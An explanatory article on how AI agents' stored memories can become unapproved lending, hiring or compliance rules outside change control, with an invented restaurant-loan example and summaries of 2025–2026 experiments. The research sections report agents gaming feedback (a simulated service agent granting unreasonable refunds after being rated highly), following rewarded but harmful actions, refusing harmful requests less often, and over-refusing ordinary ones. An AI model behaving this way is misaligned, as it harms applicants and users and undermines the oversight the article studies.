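# Agent memory as unapproved policy in credit, hiring and compliance decisions

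## What are agent memory and software change control?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a database search or an email account, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Agent memory is the text or records that an agent stores during one task and that the surrounding software adds to the model's input in later tasks. Software change control is the procedure a firm follows to request, review, test, approve, release and record a change to one of its systems, and to reverse the change if necessary. Banks use change control for the rules in their lending software. An agent with memory can pick up similar rules from its past cases, and it usually applies them to the next applicant without the rules going through change control.

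### What an agent keeps between tasks

A language model produces each answer from its weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and from the text in its context window. In a loan case, the window might hold the developer's instructions, the application form, a credit file that a tool fetched and the agent's working so far. The window empties when the task ends. *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's guide to memory in its Managed Agents service, describes this as the default, with each session starting without anything the agent built up in the last one. Developers add memory so that the agent can carry information from one session to the next.

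Agents vary widely in what they keep in memory. An agent that screens loan applications could keep raw cases, each containing the whole exchange about an application and its outcome, or a three-line summary of each. It could also keep a preference based on a loan officer's habits ("list debts before income") or a lesson from a run of cases ("for seasonal workers, ask for two years of tax returns before calculating income"). Some products also load instruction files, which people write for the agent to read at the start of every task.

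Researchers use terms from psychology for these kinds of memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls records of particular events episodic, stable facts semantic and reusable routines procedural. It also separates memory about a user from memory of the agent's own experience. The lesson about seasonal workers is procedural and comes from the agent's experience. It matters more for lending than the officer's preference does because it affects new applicants.

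Huang and colleagues count the model's weights as memory too, but weights and stored text change in different ways. Changing the weights requires a training run, which engineers start deliberately and which produces a new version of the model. Adding a memory entry (one stored item) takes a single write to a file or database and leaves the weights unchanged. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of every task, is also outside the weights, but a person normally writes it and it stays the same until someone edits it.

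A document library is easier to confuse with memory, since an agent may search both in the same way. AWS's *How it works*, the documentation for Amazon's AgentCore Memory, distinguishes memory, which holds who the user is and what happened before, from the library, which holds current information from trusted sources. Microsoft likewise tells developers to use memory for what an agent learns through interaction and a separate knowledge base for content the organization has curated. A lender's credit manual therefore belongs in the library. However, the model receives both passages from the manual and the agent's own notes as text in its context window.

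### How stored entries return to the model

Anthropic's and Microsoft's services each allow up to 10,000 entries in a single store or scope, far more than anyone would want the model to see for one application. Retrieval selects which entries the model sees for each case.

The simplest method loads the same thing every time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps an index of its notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, at the start of each conversation. The model then opens the detailed notes if it judges they are needed.

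AWS's service can search by meaning instead. In such a search, a separate model usually turns each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software does the same for the current case, then scores each entry by how closely its vector matches the case's. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the case's vector q and the entry's vector e, (q · e) / (|q| |e|). The software passes the few highest-scoring entries to the agent's model. AWS indexes an agent's general lessons by the use case written into each one, so a lesson filed under seasonal income should come up for a fruit picker but probably not for a salaried nurse.

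The score measures resemblance, not whether the entry is true, still current, or approved by anyone with authority. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry stored state from task to task, point out that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it gets a higher retrieval score.

### What commercial products write on their own

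AgentCore Memory creates long-term records only if a firm switches on at least one "strategy". A model then reads the log of raw interactions in the background, extracts what looks useful, and decides whether to add a new record, extend an old one or do nothing. Under the default instructions for storing facts, the model adds a new fact that contradicts an old one as a separate record, so both can remain.

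One strategy also compares finished episodes to write what AWS calls reflections. Each reflection has a title, a description of when it applies, concrete hints and a confidence score between 0.1 and 1.0, which the model assigns. The firm decides whether reflections draw on one user's history or on everyone's. It can also restrict who retrieves records and subscribe to a feed that reports when records are added or removed.

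Microsoft's equivalent, in its Foundry Agent Service, was still a preview in mid-2026. It creates user profiles, conversation summaries and procedural memories by default. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) explains how procedural memories work. The service reviews records of completed tasks and extracts items with instructions on "when to use" them and "what to do", then inserts the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. Microsoft reports an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks of agent tasks, which gives firms a reason to leave the feature on. Developers can inspect, edit and delete individual items in a web portal, and can set entries to expire.

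Anthropic's Managed Agents use a simpler system, in which a memory store is a folder of text files that the agent edits with the same tools it uses for any other file. The agent can read and write to the store unless the developer makes it read-only. People can view and correct the files through a web console or the API, and every change saves a new version. Anthropic may delete older versions after 30 days, though it keeps recent versions of entries still in use, and it advises customers who want a longer history to export it.

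Although Claude Code is a tool for programmers rather than lenders, it shows the separation between written policy and an agent's own notes more clearly than the others. People write the team's instructions in files and share them through version control, so colleagues can see each edit. Claude also keeps its own notes, based partly on the corrections it receives. Anthropic turns this on by default in local sessions. The notes stay on one machine, where the user can open and edit them, but teammates on other machines do not receive them.

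### How a minimum income gets into lending software

Suppose a lender's software declines anyone earning under $2,000 a month, and the credit manager wants to raise the minimum to $2,500. This means changing one number in the program. Under change control, that edit must go through a series of steps, each meant to prevent something from going wrong.

The manager first writes a request stating what should change and why, such as losses among borrowers just above the old cutoff. This guards against changes that nobody with a business reason asked for. Two years later, the request may also be the only record of the reason. A developer edits the cutoff, and a second developer reviews the edit. Reviewers mostly catch mundane mistakes, such as comparing a monthly figure with an annual one. They also catch extra lines of code that weren't part of the request.

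The lender next tests the change on a copy of the system that serves no real customers. It runs last year's applications through the old and new rules and checks which decisions change. This might reveal an error that a careful reader of the code could easily have missed: the program reads only the first person's income on a joint application, so the higher income cutoff rejects couples whose combined income meets it.

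Approval is separate from review. The reviewer checks that the code does what the request asks, while the approver, perhaps the head of credit risk, decides whether the lender wants the change. Without approval, a developer who misheard a conversation could set lending policy. Once the change is approved, someone with release rights, or an automated pipeline that checks for the approval, moves the new version into live use. Limiting release rights helps ensure that the live program is the one people tested.

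The lender keeps the request, the edit, the test results and the names of those who signed off. If an applicant complains in August about being turned down on 3 March, staff can look up which minimum applied that day. They also keep the previous version of the program so that they can restore it quickly if declines jump unexpectedly.

Most of this has standard wording in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards for computer systems. Its latest minor release was in August 2025. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces the relevant chapter for the federal programme that vets cloud services. The chapter's controls require an organization to review proposed changes and approve or reject them, test them before they are final, keep records, and retain earlier versions for rollback. Only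 FedRAMP's most demanding baseline requires testing in a separate environment.

Bank examiners had much the same list. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which sets common examination standards for US bank regulators, asked for request, review and approval procedures even for small changes. FFIEC's *Routine Modifications* adds that management should plan, test and document every change beforehand. That text comes from a 2004 booklet, which OCC's *FFIEC Information Technology Examination Handbook* (2024) records as replaced in September 2024. It is therefore evidence of long-standing practice, but not of the current wording.

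Separation of duties applies throughout the procedure: a sensitive task is divided so that no single person can complete it alone. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a republished copy of the catalogue, gives the purpose as preventing abuse of privileges and reducing the risk of malicious acts "without collusion". Without it, a developer who wants a relative's loan approved could lower the minimum for one evening and then restore it. If other people must approve and release the edit, the developer needs an accomplice. Separation also helps honest staff catch mistakes, since people who check their own work tend to read what they meant to write.

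### Why a memory entry slips past

Firms usually apply change control to code and configuration, but not to data. Code is the instructions the computer carries out. Configuration is the set of values outside the code that affect how it runs, such as a time limit or a switch that turns a feature on, and the NIST catalogue has a control for changes to those too. Data is the material the code works on, such as applications, addresses and balances. A bank adds customer records all day without a committee approving each one. That is sensible, because one customer's record ordinarily doesn't affect how the program treats the next customer.

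A memory entry can change an agent's decisions without any change to the program or its settings. It is stored as data, in a text file or a database record, and the agent creates it during ordinary work. Suppose that after a few corrections from loan officers, the agent stores the note "recommend declining applicants under $2,500 a month". Nobody requested the note. The same model inferred the rule, wrote the note and decided to keep it, with no second reviewer. Nobody tested it by running last year's applications with and without it, and the head of credit risk may not know it exists. Yet the agent can apply this income cutoff to the next application, even though adding the same cutoff in code would have required several signatures.

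Agent memory does better on records and reversal. Anthropic's version history would show when the note appeared and which session wrote it, and a developer could restore the earlier text by hand. But the service keeps only some versions, so if an applicant complained in August about a decision made in March, the relevant version might be gone unless the lender had exported the history.

Firms can add the missing steps themselves. Anthropic mentions review workflows as one use of its programming interface. In *Agent memory is a review problem now*, a developer writing as hefty argues that agents should propose entries for the team to accept, edit or reject, though the post is an opinion not backed by a trial. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored state than to governing it. They call validation of new entries "the missing gate".

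This problem is older than agents. A lender can move its minimum income from the program's code into a parameter table, which the program looks up, so that credit staff can change the figure without waiting for a software release. The figure is still policy even though it is stored as data. Spreadsheets cause similar problems. If an analyst calculates cut-offs for each region in a spreadsheet and staff copy them into the lending system, a mistyped formula can change who gets a loan without any change to the program.

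A firm can deal with both by classifying the table or the workbook as configuration and requiring a second person to approve edits. The older guidance doesn't prevent this. FFIEC's *Change Management*, an archived page from an earlier examiner handbook, told large and complex institutions to define "change" for themselves, and the NIST catalogue also leaves organizations to decide which types of change they control. Definitions written before agents came into use are unlikely to mention the notes agents keep.

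Memory would still be harder to bring under change control than a parameter table. A table row that reads 2,500 has one meaning, and known code reads it every time. A memory entry in plain English has an effect only when retrieval selects it, and only as far as the model follows it. Anthropic describes even Claude Code's instruction files as context, not enforced configuration. Staff also change a lending table deliberately, whereas an agent may add memory entries every day as a by-product of its work.

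A learned rule is one or more entries in an agent's memory that regularly decide the outcome for a class of cases, though nobody has approved them as policy. Must a firm answer for a learned rule about loans, interviews or compliance alerts as it would for the same rule in code? If so, how can it find and control such rules?

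## How does a remembered case become a rule?

A learned rule can begin with a few ordinary cases. Someone gives the agent feedback, the agent writes a lesson from it, and the agent retrieves that lesson when a similar case arrives. If the model follows the lesson, the new decision can look like evidence that the lesson was right. An invented example shows how a bank could unintentionally come to refuse good applicants this way.

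### Three restaurant files

A bank uses an agent to prepare about 600 small-business loan applications a month. The agent reads each file and recommends approval or decline. An underwriter, the employee who decides on the loan, then reviews the recommendation. The bank's written policy sets the minimum income at 1.25 times debt payments, so a business that earns $10,000 a month can have up to $8,000 in monthly debt payments.

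The underwriter sends back about 60 files a month for correction. This month, three of them are for restaurants that opened less than two years ago. The agent had recommended approving all three. One file is missing a page of the tax return. In another, the agent copied the wrong loan amount from the application form. The third has no signature. The underwriter types each reason into a comment box and sets the file's status to "returned". She has no objection to lending to new restaurants and expects to approve all three loans once the files are corrected.

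After each case the agent stores a short summary containing the type of business, its age, the income ratio, the agent's recommendation and the final status. The summary leaves out the underwriter's comment. At the end of the month the agent looks through its returned files for lessons and writes a new entry: "restaurants under two years old: recommend decline".

The following week a noodle bar applies. It has been open for sixteen months and earns $7,000 a month against debt payments of $5,000, a ratio of 1.4. The software retrieves the note, and the agent recommends declining. The underwriter has thirty files to get through that day, and caution about a new restaurant seems reasonable, so she agrees. The agent stores another summary, which records that it recommended declining a young restaurant and the underwriter agreed. Nobody at the bank chose a reason for the refusal, but the bank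 may now have to give the owner one.

### Why decisions change when the weights do not

Two equations describe the cycle. In them, x(t) is the case at step t, M(t) is the memory at that step, d(t) is the agent's decision, and f(t) is the feedback on that decision. R stands for retrieval, U for the memory update, and p_θ for the model with weights θ.

d(t) ~ p_θ( d | x(t), R(M(t), x(t)) )

M(t+1) = U( M(t), x(t), d(t), f(t) )

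In the first line, the model assigns a probability to each possible decision, given the case and the retrieved entries, and the agent samples its decision from those probabilities. The second line produces the memory for the next case. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar pair of equations and describes them as a feedback loop, because the agent's decisions affect what it writes to memory, which in turn affects its later decisions. One bad write can therefore corrupt the memory for many steps.

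The weights θ are the same at every step, but the rule the agent applies to a case is the whole right-hand side of the first equation, which includes M(t). If a new entry changes what R returns for the noodle bar, the probabilities change too.

*MemRL* (2026) separates the contributions of retrieval and the model. Adapted to the loan case, its formula is:

P(decline | x, M) = Σ μ(m | x, M) · p_θ(decline | x, m)

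The sum runs over the entries m, and μ is the probability that retrieval selects each one. Suppose the model would recommend declining a file like the noodle bar's 5% of the time without the note and 90% of the time with it. If retrieval brings up the note for 80% of such files, the overall chance of a decline is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%, up from 5% with the same weights. These numbers are invented, but there is good evidence that the content of memory has this kind of influence. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced retrieved experience with other instructions of equal length, and their agents' behaviour went back to roughly where it had started.

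*MemRL* calls the left-hand side of its formula the agent's policy, which in machine learning means whatever maps situations to actions. The agent's policy in this sense has changed, although the bank's written credit policy still requires only a ratio of 1.25.

### How current methods write lessons

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) describe an early method for turning past work into reusable memory. Their agent carries out tasks on websites. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, the model extracts routines that could help with other tasks and adds them to memory. Wang and colleagues instruct the model to replace the details of the case with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". This simple form of generalisation makes a record of one purchase useful for the next.

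Later routines can build on earlier ones. The agent first learned to find a place on a map by its name, then used those steps as the start of a routine for finding the place's zip code. In lending, a note about restaurants could similarly become the basis for a broader note about new food businesses, including bakeries and food trucks.

Agent Workflow Memory keeps nothing from tasks that the judge marks as failures. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to failures. A model first labels the finished task a success or a failure, without seeing the right answer. It then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. The lessons cover why the approach worked or, if the task failed, what went wrong and how to prevent it. Ouyang and colleagues ask for lessons that apply across tasks, not just to a particular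 website or request. The software adds the lessons to the memory without merging or removing any.

The labels are often wrong. On a set of online shopping tasks, the judge agreed with the correct answer only 72.7% of the time, so the lesson-writer received the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of the tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that the agent's success rate was similar when the judge was anywhere from 70% to 90% accurate. This is reassuring about the agent's average performance but less so for a lender, because a wrong lesson about a small group of applicants could do them a lot of harm while barely changing the average.

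*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between three roles, which the same model can play in turn. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector examines the attempt for lessons, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries for a "playbook". Ordinary code, not a model, then merges the new entries into the playbook. It also compares entries by meaning to remove near-duplicates. Each entry carries an identifier and a count of how often it has proved helpful or harmful.

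In one worked example in the Curator's instructions, a single case becomes a rule. An agent had to add up payments involving a user's roommates. It guessed who the roommates were from words such as "rent" in the payment descriptions, and got 79 when the answer was 1,068. The resulting entry, which the Curator files under "strategies_and_hard_rules", requires the agent always to identify people from the phone's contact list and never from such clues.

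It's a good rule even though it comes from one failure, because the Reflector had the correct program and a test report to show why the attempt had failed. The restaurant note comes from three cases but has much weaker support, since the agent had nothing comparable to show why the files came back. Ding and colleagues warn that a lesson from a single failed run can become "a plausible but unproven durable rule". More cases don't remove that danger if none of the records contains the cause.

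The published tests of these methods all use tasks with checkable answers, such as navigating websites, fixing software or labelling figures in financial reports. None involves deciding who gets a loan, so the restaurant case is an inference from how the methods work rather than an account of something that happened at a bank.

### Where the cause was lost

When the agent wrote its summaries, it recorded a missing tax page, a wrong amount and a missing signature all as "returned", so the bank lost the reason for each return. Everything the agent did afterwards relied on records that no longer distinguished between these reasons.

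The lesson-writing step then made the loss worse in two ways. First, it turned "returned" into "decline". The underwriter had asked for corrections, but the summaries didn't show that a returned file might still lead to a loan. Second, the agent looked for what the returned files had in common without checking the files that went through. If young restaurants make up 4% of the bank's applications, about 24 apply in a month. Three were returned, so about 21 went through without trouble.

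Three returns could also easily occur by chance. If the underwriter's 60 returns had nothing to do with the type of business, on average 2.4 of them would be young restaurants, and the chance of three or more would be about 43%. That figure is for one description chosen in advance. An agent looking for patterns could equally have noticed three florists or three applicants from the same town, so it was almost bound to find some pattern.

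One version of ReasoningBank has a partial safeguard against this. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the model compares the attempts to find how the successes differ from the failures. A bank can't process the same applicant five times and see which decision was right, but it could have the agent compare returned files with similar files that passed. That comparison would probably have prevented the restaurant note.

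A more capable model can help only if the comments are in its input. Given the three comments side by side, a good current model would very likely detect that they had nothing to do with restaurants. But if the loan system sends the agent only a status code, or an earlier step has already dropped the comments, a more capable model will write the same mistaken lesson in better words.

Rewriting a memory can also erase reasons. Zhang and colleagues describe an older method in which a model rewrote its entire memory after every task. In one case, a single rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to 122, and accuracy fell below that of an agent with no memory. Their own method avoids this by adding and editing separate entries. The drawback for the bank is that a bad note also stays intact until the software prunes it or someone corrects it.

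### How the note brings in its own evidence

Methods differ in how they retrieve entries. ReasoningBank compares the new task with the tasks that produced earlier lessons, not with the lessons. By default, it retrieves lessons from only the most similar task. If the noodle bar's application closely resembled one of the three restaurant files, lessons from that file could be the only memory the model received. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model receives the whole playbook and has to work out which entries are relevant.

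In both cases the model is free to ignore an entry. Ouyang and colleagues tell it to use memory items when they seem relevant, and to discuss each one before acting. But Wang and colleagues found that agents had some trouble recognising when to depart from a stored routine. *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (2025) describes a stricter use of stored rules, in which the model proposes an action and software enforces the rules by blocking it if they don't allow it.

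The bank's written policy might not stop the model from following the restaurant note. The policy sets a minimum ratio of 1.25, and lenders often have other reasons for turning down applicants who meet the minimum. The model can treat the note as one of those reasons. An entry that read "approve at 1.1" would directly contradict the policy, so the model or a reviewer would be more likely to notice it.

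Once the agent starts recommending declines, the bank usually can't tell which ones were mistakes, because declined applicants never get the chance to repay. It does find out about bad approvals, when the payments stop. Credit analysts have long known this problem from building scoring models, where they have repayment records only for the people they accepted. The underwriter could catch a mistaken decline, but in the noodle bar's case she agreed with the agent. A system that counts helpful and harmful uses of a memory could easily count this use as helpful because she agreed.

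This also limits what automatic clean-up can do. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that withholds an entry when newer evidence contradicts, revokes or supersedes it. That would help if the bank changed its policy on restaurants and recorded the change in the agent's memory. It would help much less in this case, because the note prevents the loans that might have contradicted it. Poor feedback is also a more general problem. Zhang and colleagues found that their method could make results worse when it had no reliable signal of success, and attributed this to misleading material in the memory.

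### What changes when agents share a memory

So far the bank has had one agent with its own memory. Many firms will run several copies of an agent, and AWS already lets a customer build general lessons from everyone's history. If agents share a memory and one learns that a tax form has changed, all of them can handle it properly the same day. Huang and colleagues mention an early example from software development, MetaGPT, where a team of agents shares a memory of the project's specifications.

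The most immediate effect of a shared memory is that the restaurant note, which came from one underwriter's paperwork, also affects applicants whose files go to other underwriters. None of those colleagues saw the three original files, so they have little reason to suspect where the recommendation came from.

Sharing also makes weak evidence look stronger. Suppose ten agents rely on the same note to recommend declining a young restaurant, and ten underwriters agree in response to those recommendations. The agreements aren't independent, but anyone reading the memory would see ten separate confirmations. The only independent evidence is still the original three files, which didn't support the note.

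The bank would also lose a useful warning sign. If each agent had its own memory, one might decline 73% of young restaurants while the others declined 5%, and a manager comparing them would see that something was wrong. If all the agents use the same note, their decisions agree, so the manager would have to compare this month's decisions with last month's to notice the shift, and might easily attribute it to a change in the applicants.

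Replacing the model might not help either, since the memory is separate from it. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists as an advantage of its approach that learned text can be transferred between models, and tests moving it from stronger models to weaker ones. The transfer loses some performance, but a sentence as simple as the restaurant note would probably carry over.

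### When does an entry count as a learned rule?

Most memory entries aren't rules about applicants, and treating them all as rules would make memory useless. An entry, or a group of entries, is a learned rule if it meets four conditions:

1. It recurs: retrieval brings it up repeatedly for a recognisable class of cases.
2. It settles outcomes: without it, the agent would usually decide those cases differently.
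3. It reaches other people's cases, beyond the ones that produced it.
4. Nobody with authority over the policy has approved it.

Ding and colleagues describe any item of stored state by six properties, which provide much of the information needed to apply this test. A firm should be able to state all six for any entry.

| Property | Question | Answer for the restaurant note |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits the entry to influence an action? | Only the agent's ability to write to its memory |
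| Scope | Which users, tasks and periods may it apply to? | All young restaurants, with no end date |
| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace or lock it? | Staff and the agent can both edit it |
| Provenance | Which sources and changes produced it? | Three summaries that omit the underwriter's reasons |
| Recoverability | Can the firm undo the entry and its effects? | Staff can delete the note, but must also trace the refused applicants |
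| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | The agent uses it as policy |

Scope bears on the third condition and authority on the fourth. Actionability helps with the second, although an entry's wording can mislead. "Young restaurants often have incomplete files" sounds like evidence, yet a model might decline an application because of it. Running the same cases with and without the entry is the reliable way to check whether it changes decisions. Recurrence depends on how the agent uses an entry, so it isn't one of the six properties, and the firm needs a log of what retrieval returned for each case to detect it. Provenance, mutability and recoverability matter most once the firm has found a rule and has to decide what to do about it.

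The restaurant note meets the second, third and fourth conditions as soon as the agent applies it to the noodle bar. It meets the first after the agent has used it for a few more restaurants. No set number of cases makes a pattern regular, so the bank has to choose one. For large loans that it considers only twice a year, two cases might be enough.

The underwriter's agreement doesn't count as approval. She accepted one recommendation about one applicant, possibly without knowing that the note existed, and she may have no authority to set credit policy. If the head of credit risk read the note and adopted a two-year minimum for restaurants, it would become policy instead of a learned rule. The distinction depends on who made the decision, not on whether the rule is sensible.

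Some entries fall outside the test. A loan officer's preference for seeing debts listed before income recurs, but it doesn't determine who gets a loan. A lesson to ask seasonal workers for two years of tax returns is harder to classify, because it looks procedural but can determine outcomes. If many applicants can't produce the returns and their applications lapse, the lesson has the same effect as a cutoff.

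A rule may also exist without being written down. An agent that stores only raw cases could retrieve several declined applications from restaurants whenever a new restaurant applies, and the model could decline that one too. Searching the memory for words like "decline" or "always" would then miss the rule. There may also be few tools for establishing what authorises a memory to influence an action. In Ding and colleagues' survey, only 72 works dealt with that question, while 160 dealt with whether stored state can change.

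### Human staff form habits too

A sceptical banker might reply that this is not new, and that an agent's notes should not be held to a higher standard than an underwriter's hunches. An underwriter who has trouble with three restaurant files may become wary of restaurants, and no bank puts that hunch through change control.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave this objection its best-known support in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. These workers have too many cases, too little time and goals that are often vague or in conflict. To cope, they develop routines and sort people into simplified types. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy, because they determine what the public receives. He also described workers favouring the clients most likely to count as successes.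 An agent that recommends declining a certain kind of applicant because their files tend to be returned does something similar.

Lipsky wrote about public services, but his account fits a busy lending desk well enough. It shows that a written policy has never fully described how an organisation decides. Unwritten rules can still do harm, though. Lipsky argued that front-line habits should be taken seriously as policy, and organisations do try to manage them through training, supervision, second reviews and appeals. The objection is right that firms shouldn't expect perfection from agents when they don't get it from staff. But the controls they use for staff rely on features of human habits that agent memory doesn't always share.

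One difference is speed. An underwriter's suspicion of restaurants would probably build up over months, leaving time for a supervisor to notice or for a few creditworthy restaurants to change her mind. The agent's note takes effect on the next case. Wang and colleagues' agent made most of its gains on one set of tasks within about 40 examples. A bank handling 600 files a month would process that many in a day or two.

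Habits also vary between underwriters. If one dislikes restaurants, her colleagues may not, so an applicant may reach a more sympathetic underwriter. The first underwriter may also make exceptions, for instance for an owner who ran another restaurant for twenty years. A shared note gives every agent the same text, although the model won't follow it identically each time. This consistency is useful when the rule is good, since applicants with similar finances should get similar answers, but it also means that a bad rule will affect most of the applicants it covers.

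A person's habit usually affects only their own cases unless they pass it on by training or talking to others, and it often ends when they leave. An agent's memory entry can apply across every branch at once and remain after the underwriter whose feedback led to it has retired.

An agent's notes are easier to inspect than an underwriter's habits. A manager can ask an underwriter how she judges restaurants, but she may not be aware of her habits, and she may give a respectable reason for a decision she made on instinct. The agent's note is a sentence in a file, which staff can search for and delete. ReasoningBank keeps the original record of each task alongside the lessons, although the model sees only a lesson's title and content. If a bank's system did the same, a reviewer could trace the restaurant note back to the three files and find the comments that the summaries left out. In one of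 their financial tests, Zhang and colleagues also have the model list the entries it used, which would give the reviewer a place to start. The bank can also process the noodle bar's file again without the note, but an underwriter can't decide again as though she had never seen the three restaurants.

These advantages depend on the bank keeping the records and someone looking at them. A memory may hold thousands of entries, and a harmless-looking one can have a large effect if the agent retrieves it often. A manager who read the restaurant note would learn what the agent had written, but not how many applicants the note had affected or whether the model would have declined them anyway.

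## What have experiments shown about memory changing decisions?

Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments comparing what agents decide with and without particular memories. They found that memory often changes what an agent does and can do harm even when every entry looks harmless on its own. The size of the effect varies greatly between models. All the studies described here are simulations or benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and none follows an agent that builds its memory from real loan, hiring or compliance decisions.

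### Doing what earned a good rating

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 handwritten cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gives the model a list of past actions with the feedback on each, followed by a new request. An action with a good record would now harm the user or the firm. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

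Shao and colleagues tested seven models and had both a language model and a person judge the answers. When given the history, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. No model did so without the history, so the models were evidently capable of a better answer and the history led them away from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst and GPT-5 did best.

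Shao and colleagues wrote the cases to make past success conflict with the right action, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often a real service agent goes wrong. The figure also depends on the model. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases with smaller Qwen models, which did not follow the history in 54% to 73% of them before any further training.

In a longer simulation, Shao and colleagues had an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, deal with simulated customers for 100 rounds and keep its experiences in memory. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. A firm that had checked this agent at round 50 would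 have found nothing wrong, although the exact round means little because this was one simulation with only ten test requests at each check.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the effect of feedback in *MemEvoBench*. They filled an agent's memory with both correct and misleading entries, then gave the agent three related requests in turn. In some runs, a language model playing a biased user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, and the software stored this feedback with the agent's answers. By the third round, the nine models behaved unsafely 87.8% of the time on average, compared with about 80% without the feedback.

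That gap of about eight points is a better measure of the feedback's effect than the rise over the three rounds. Xie and colleagues report that rise as 71.6% to 87.8%, but their results table gives a first-round average of about 75%. Two Qwen models also did worse in later rounds when they had no memory, so the later requests were probably harder.

Memory made a large difference on questions asking for advice. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27.3% of these questions without memory and 67.0% with it. But on tasks that required tools such as email, the two models that Xie and colleagues tested with and without memory did about as badly in both cases, so the misleading entries didn't cause most of those failures.

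Both teams tried telling the agent to be careful. Shao and colleagues added a reminder that memories were for reference only and that the agent must make its own decision. This takes little effort and reduced the average unsafe rate in their cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Xie and colleagues' safety instructions reduced unsafe answers to advice questions from 76.2% to 55.5% in the first round, but hardly helped on the tasks with tools.

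Letting the agent correct its memory worked better. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web and rewrite misleading entries, its first-round unsafe rate on advice questions fell from 67.0% to 19.0%. On the tasks with tools, where it could rewrite entries but not search, the rate fell from 74.7% to 54.2%. Web search is useful for checking a false claim about medicine, but it would be little help in checking a bank's note about young restaurants, because the evidence against it is in the bank's own files.

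### Repeating old cases, mistakes included

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembled one in memory, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right, but spreads the mistake to new tasks when it was wrong.

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored examples, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

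| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tests with the same retrieved examples, but replaced the agent's own output in each with the correct path. When the agent stored everything, or relied on the language model's judgement, it fell further and further behind this corrected version. Its stored mistakes led to new ones, which it also stored.

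Strict selection of memory entries gave the best results on all three tasks, but it required the right answer for every case. Lenders lack those answers, especially for the applicants they decline. The realistic substitute is a language model as judge, which nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records but made the driving agent perform worse than adding no entries at all.

The effect of deleting entries also depended on a good judge. Xiong and colleagues removed entries whose later uses had gone badly. When the right answers were available to judge those uses, this raised accuracy on hospital records from 38.9% to 42.7%. When they also deleted entries that the agent rarely retrieved, it did equally well with 248 records instead of 1,012. When the language model was the judge, deleting entries based on how their later uses had gone cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, which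 suggests that automatic deletion can remove good lessons along with bad ones.

### Harmless entries that still do harm

An agent can behave worse even after storing only successful work on ordinary tasks, without the misleading or mistaken material used in the studies above. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models experience of harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful requests. All seven became more likely to carry out the harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On one set of browser tasks, the rate at which GPT-4o carried them out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23%.

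Zhao and colleagues read cases in which retrieved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the entries described how to get a task done but not when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, although each entry was harmless. Shao and colleagues saw a similar effect in a programming agent. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary software tasks. Reminding it that memories were only references raised refusals to 66.9%.

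Adding examples of refusals to memory made Zhao and colleagues' agents safer, but the agents also began to refuse ordinary requests. Something similar could plausibly happen in lending, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test credit decisions and few loan applications are harmful requests. An agent that stores mostly declined applications may become more inclined to decline, and adding approvals to balance them could make it too inclined to approve.

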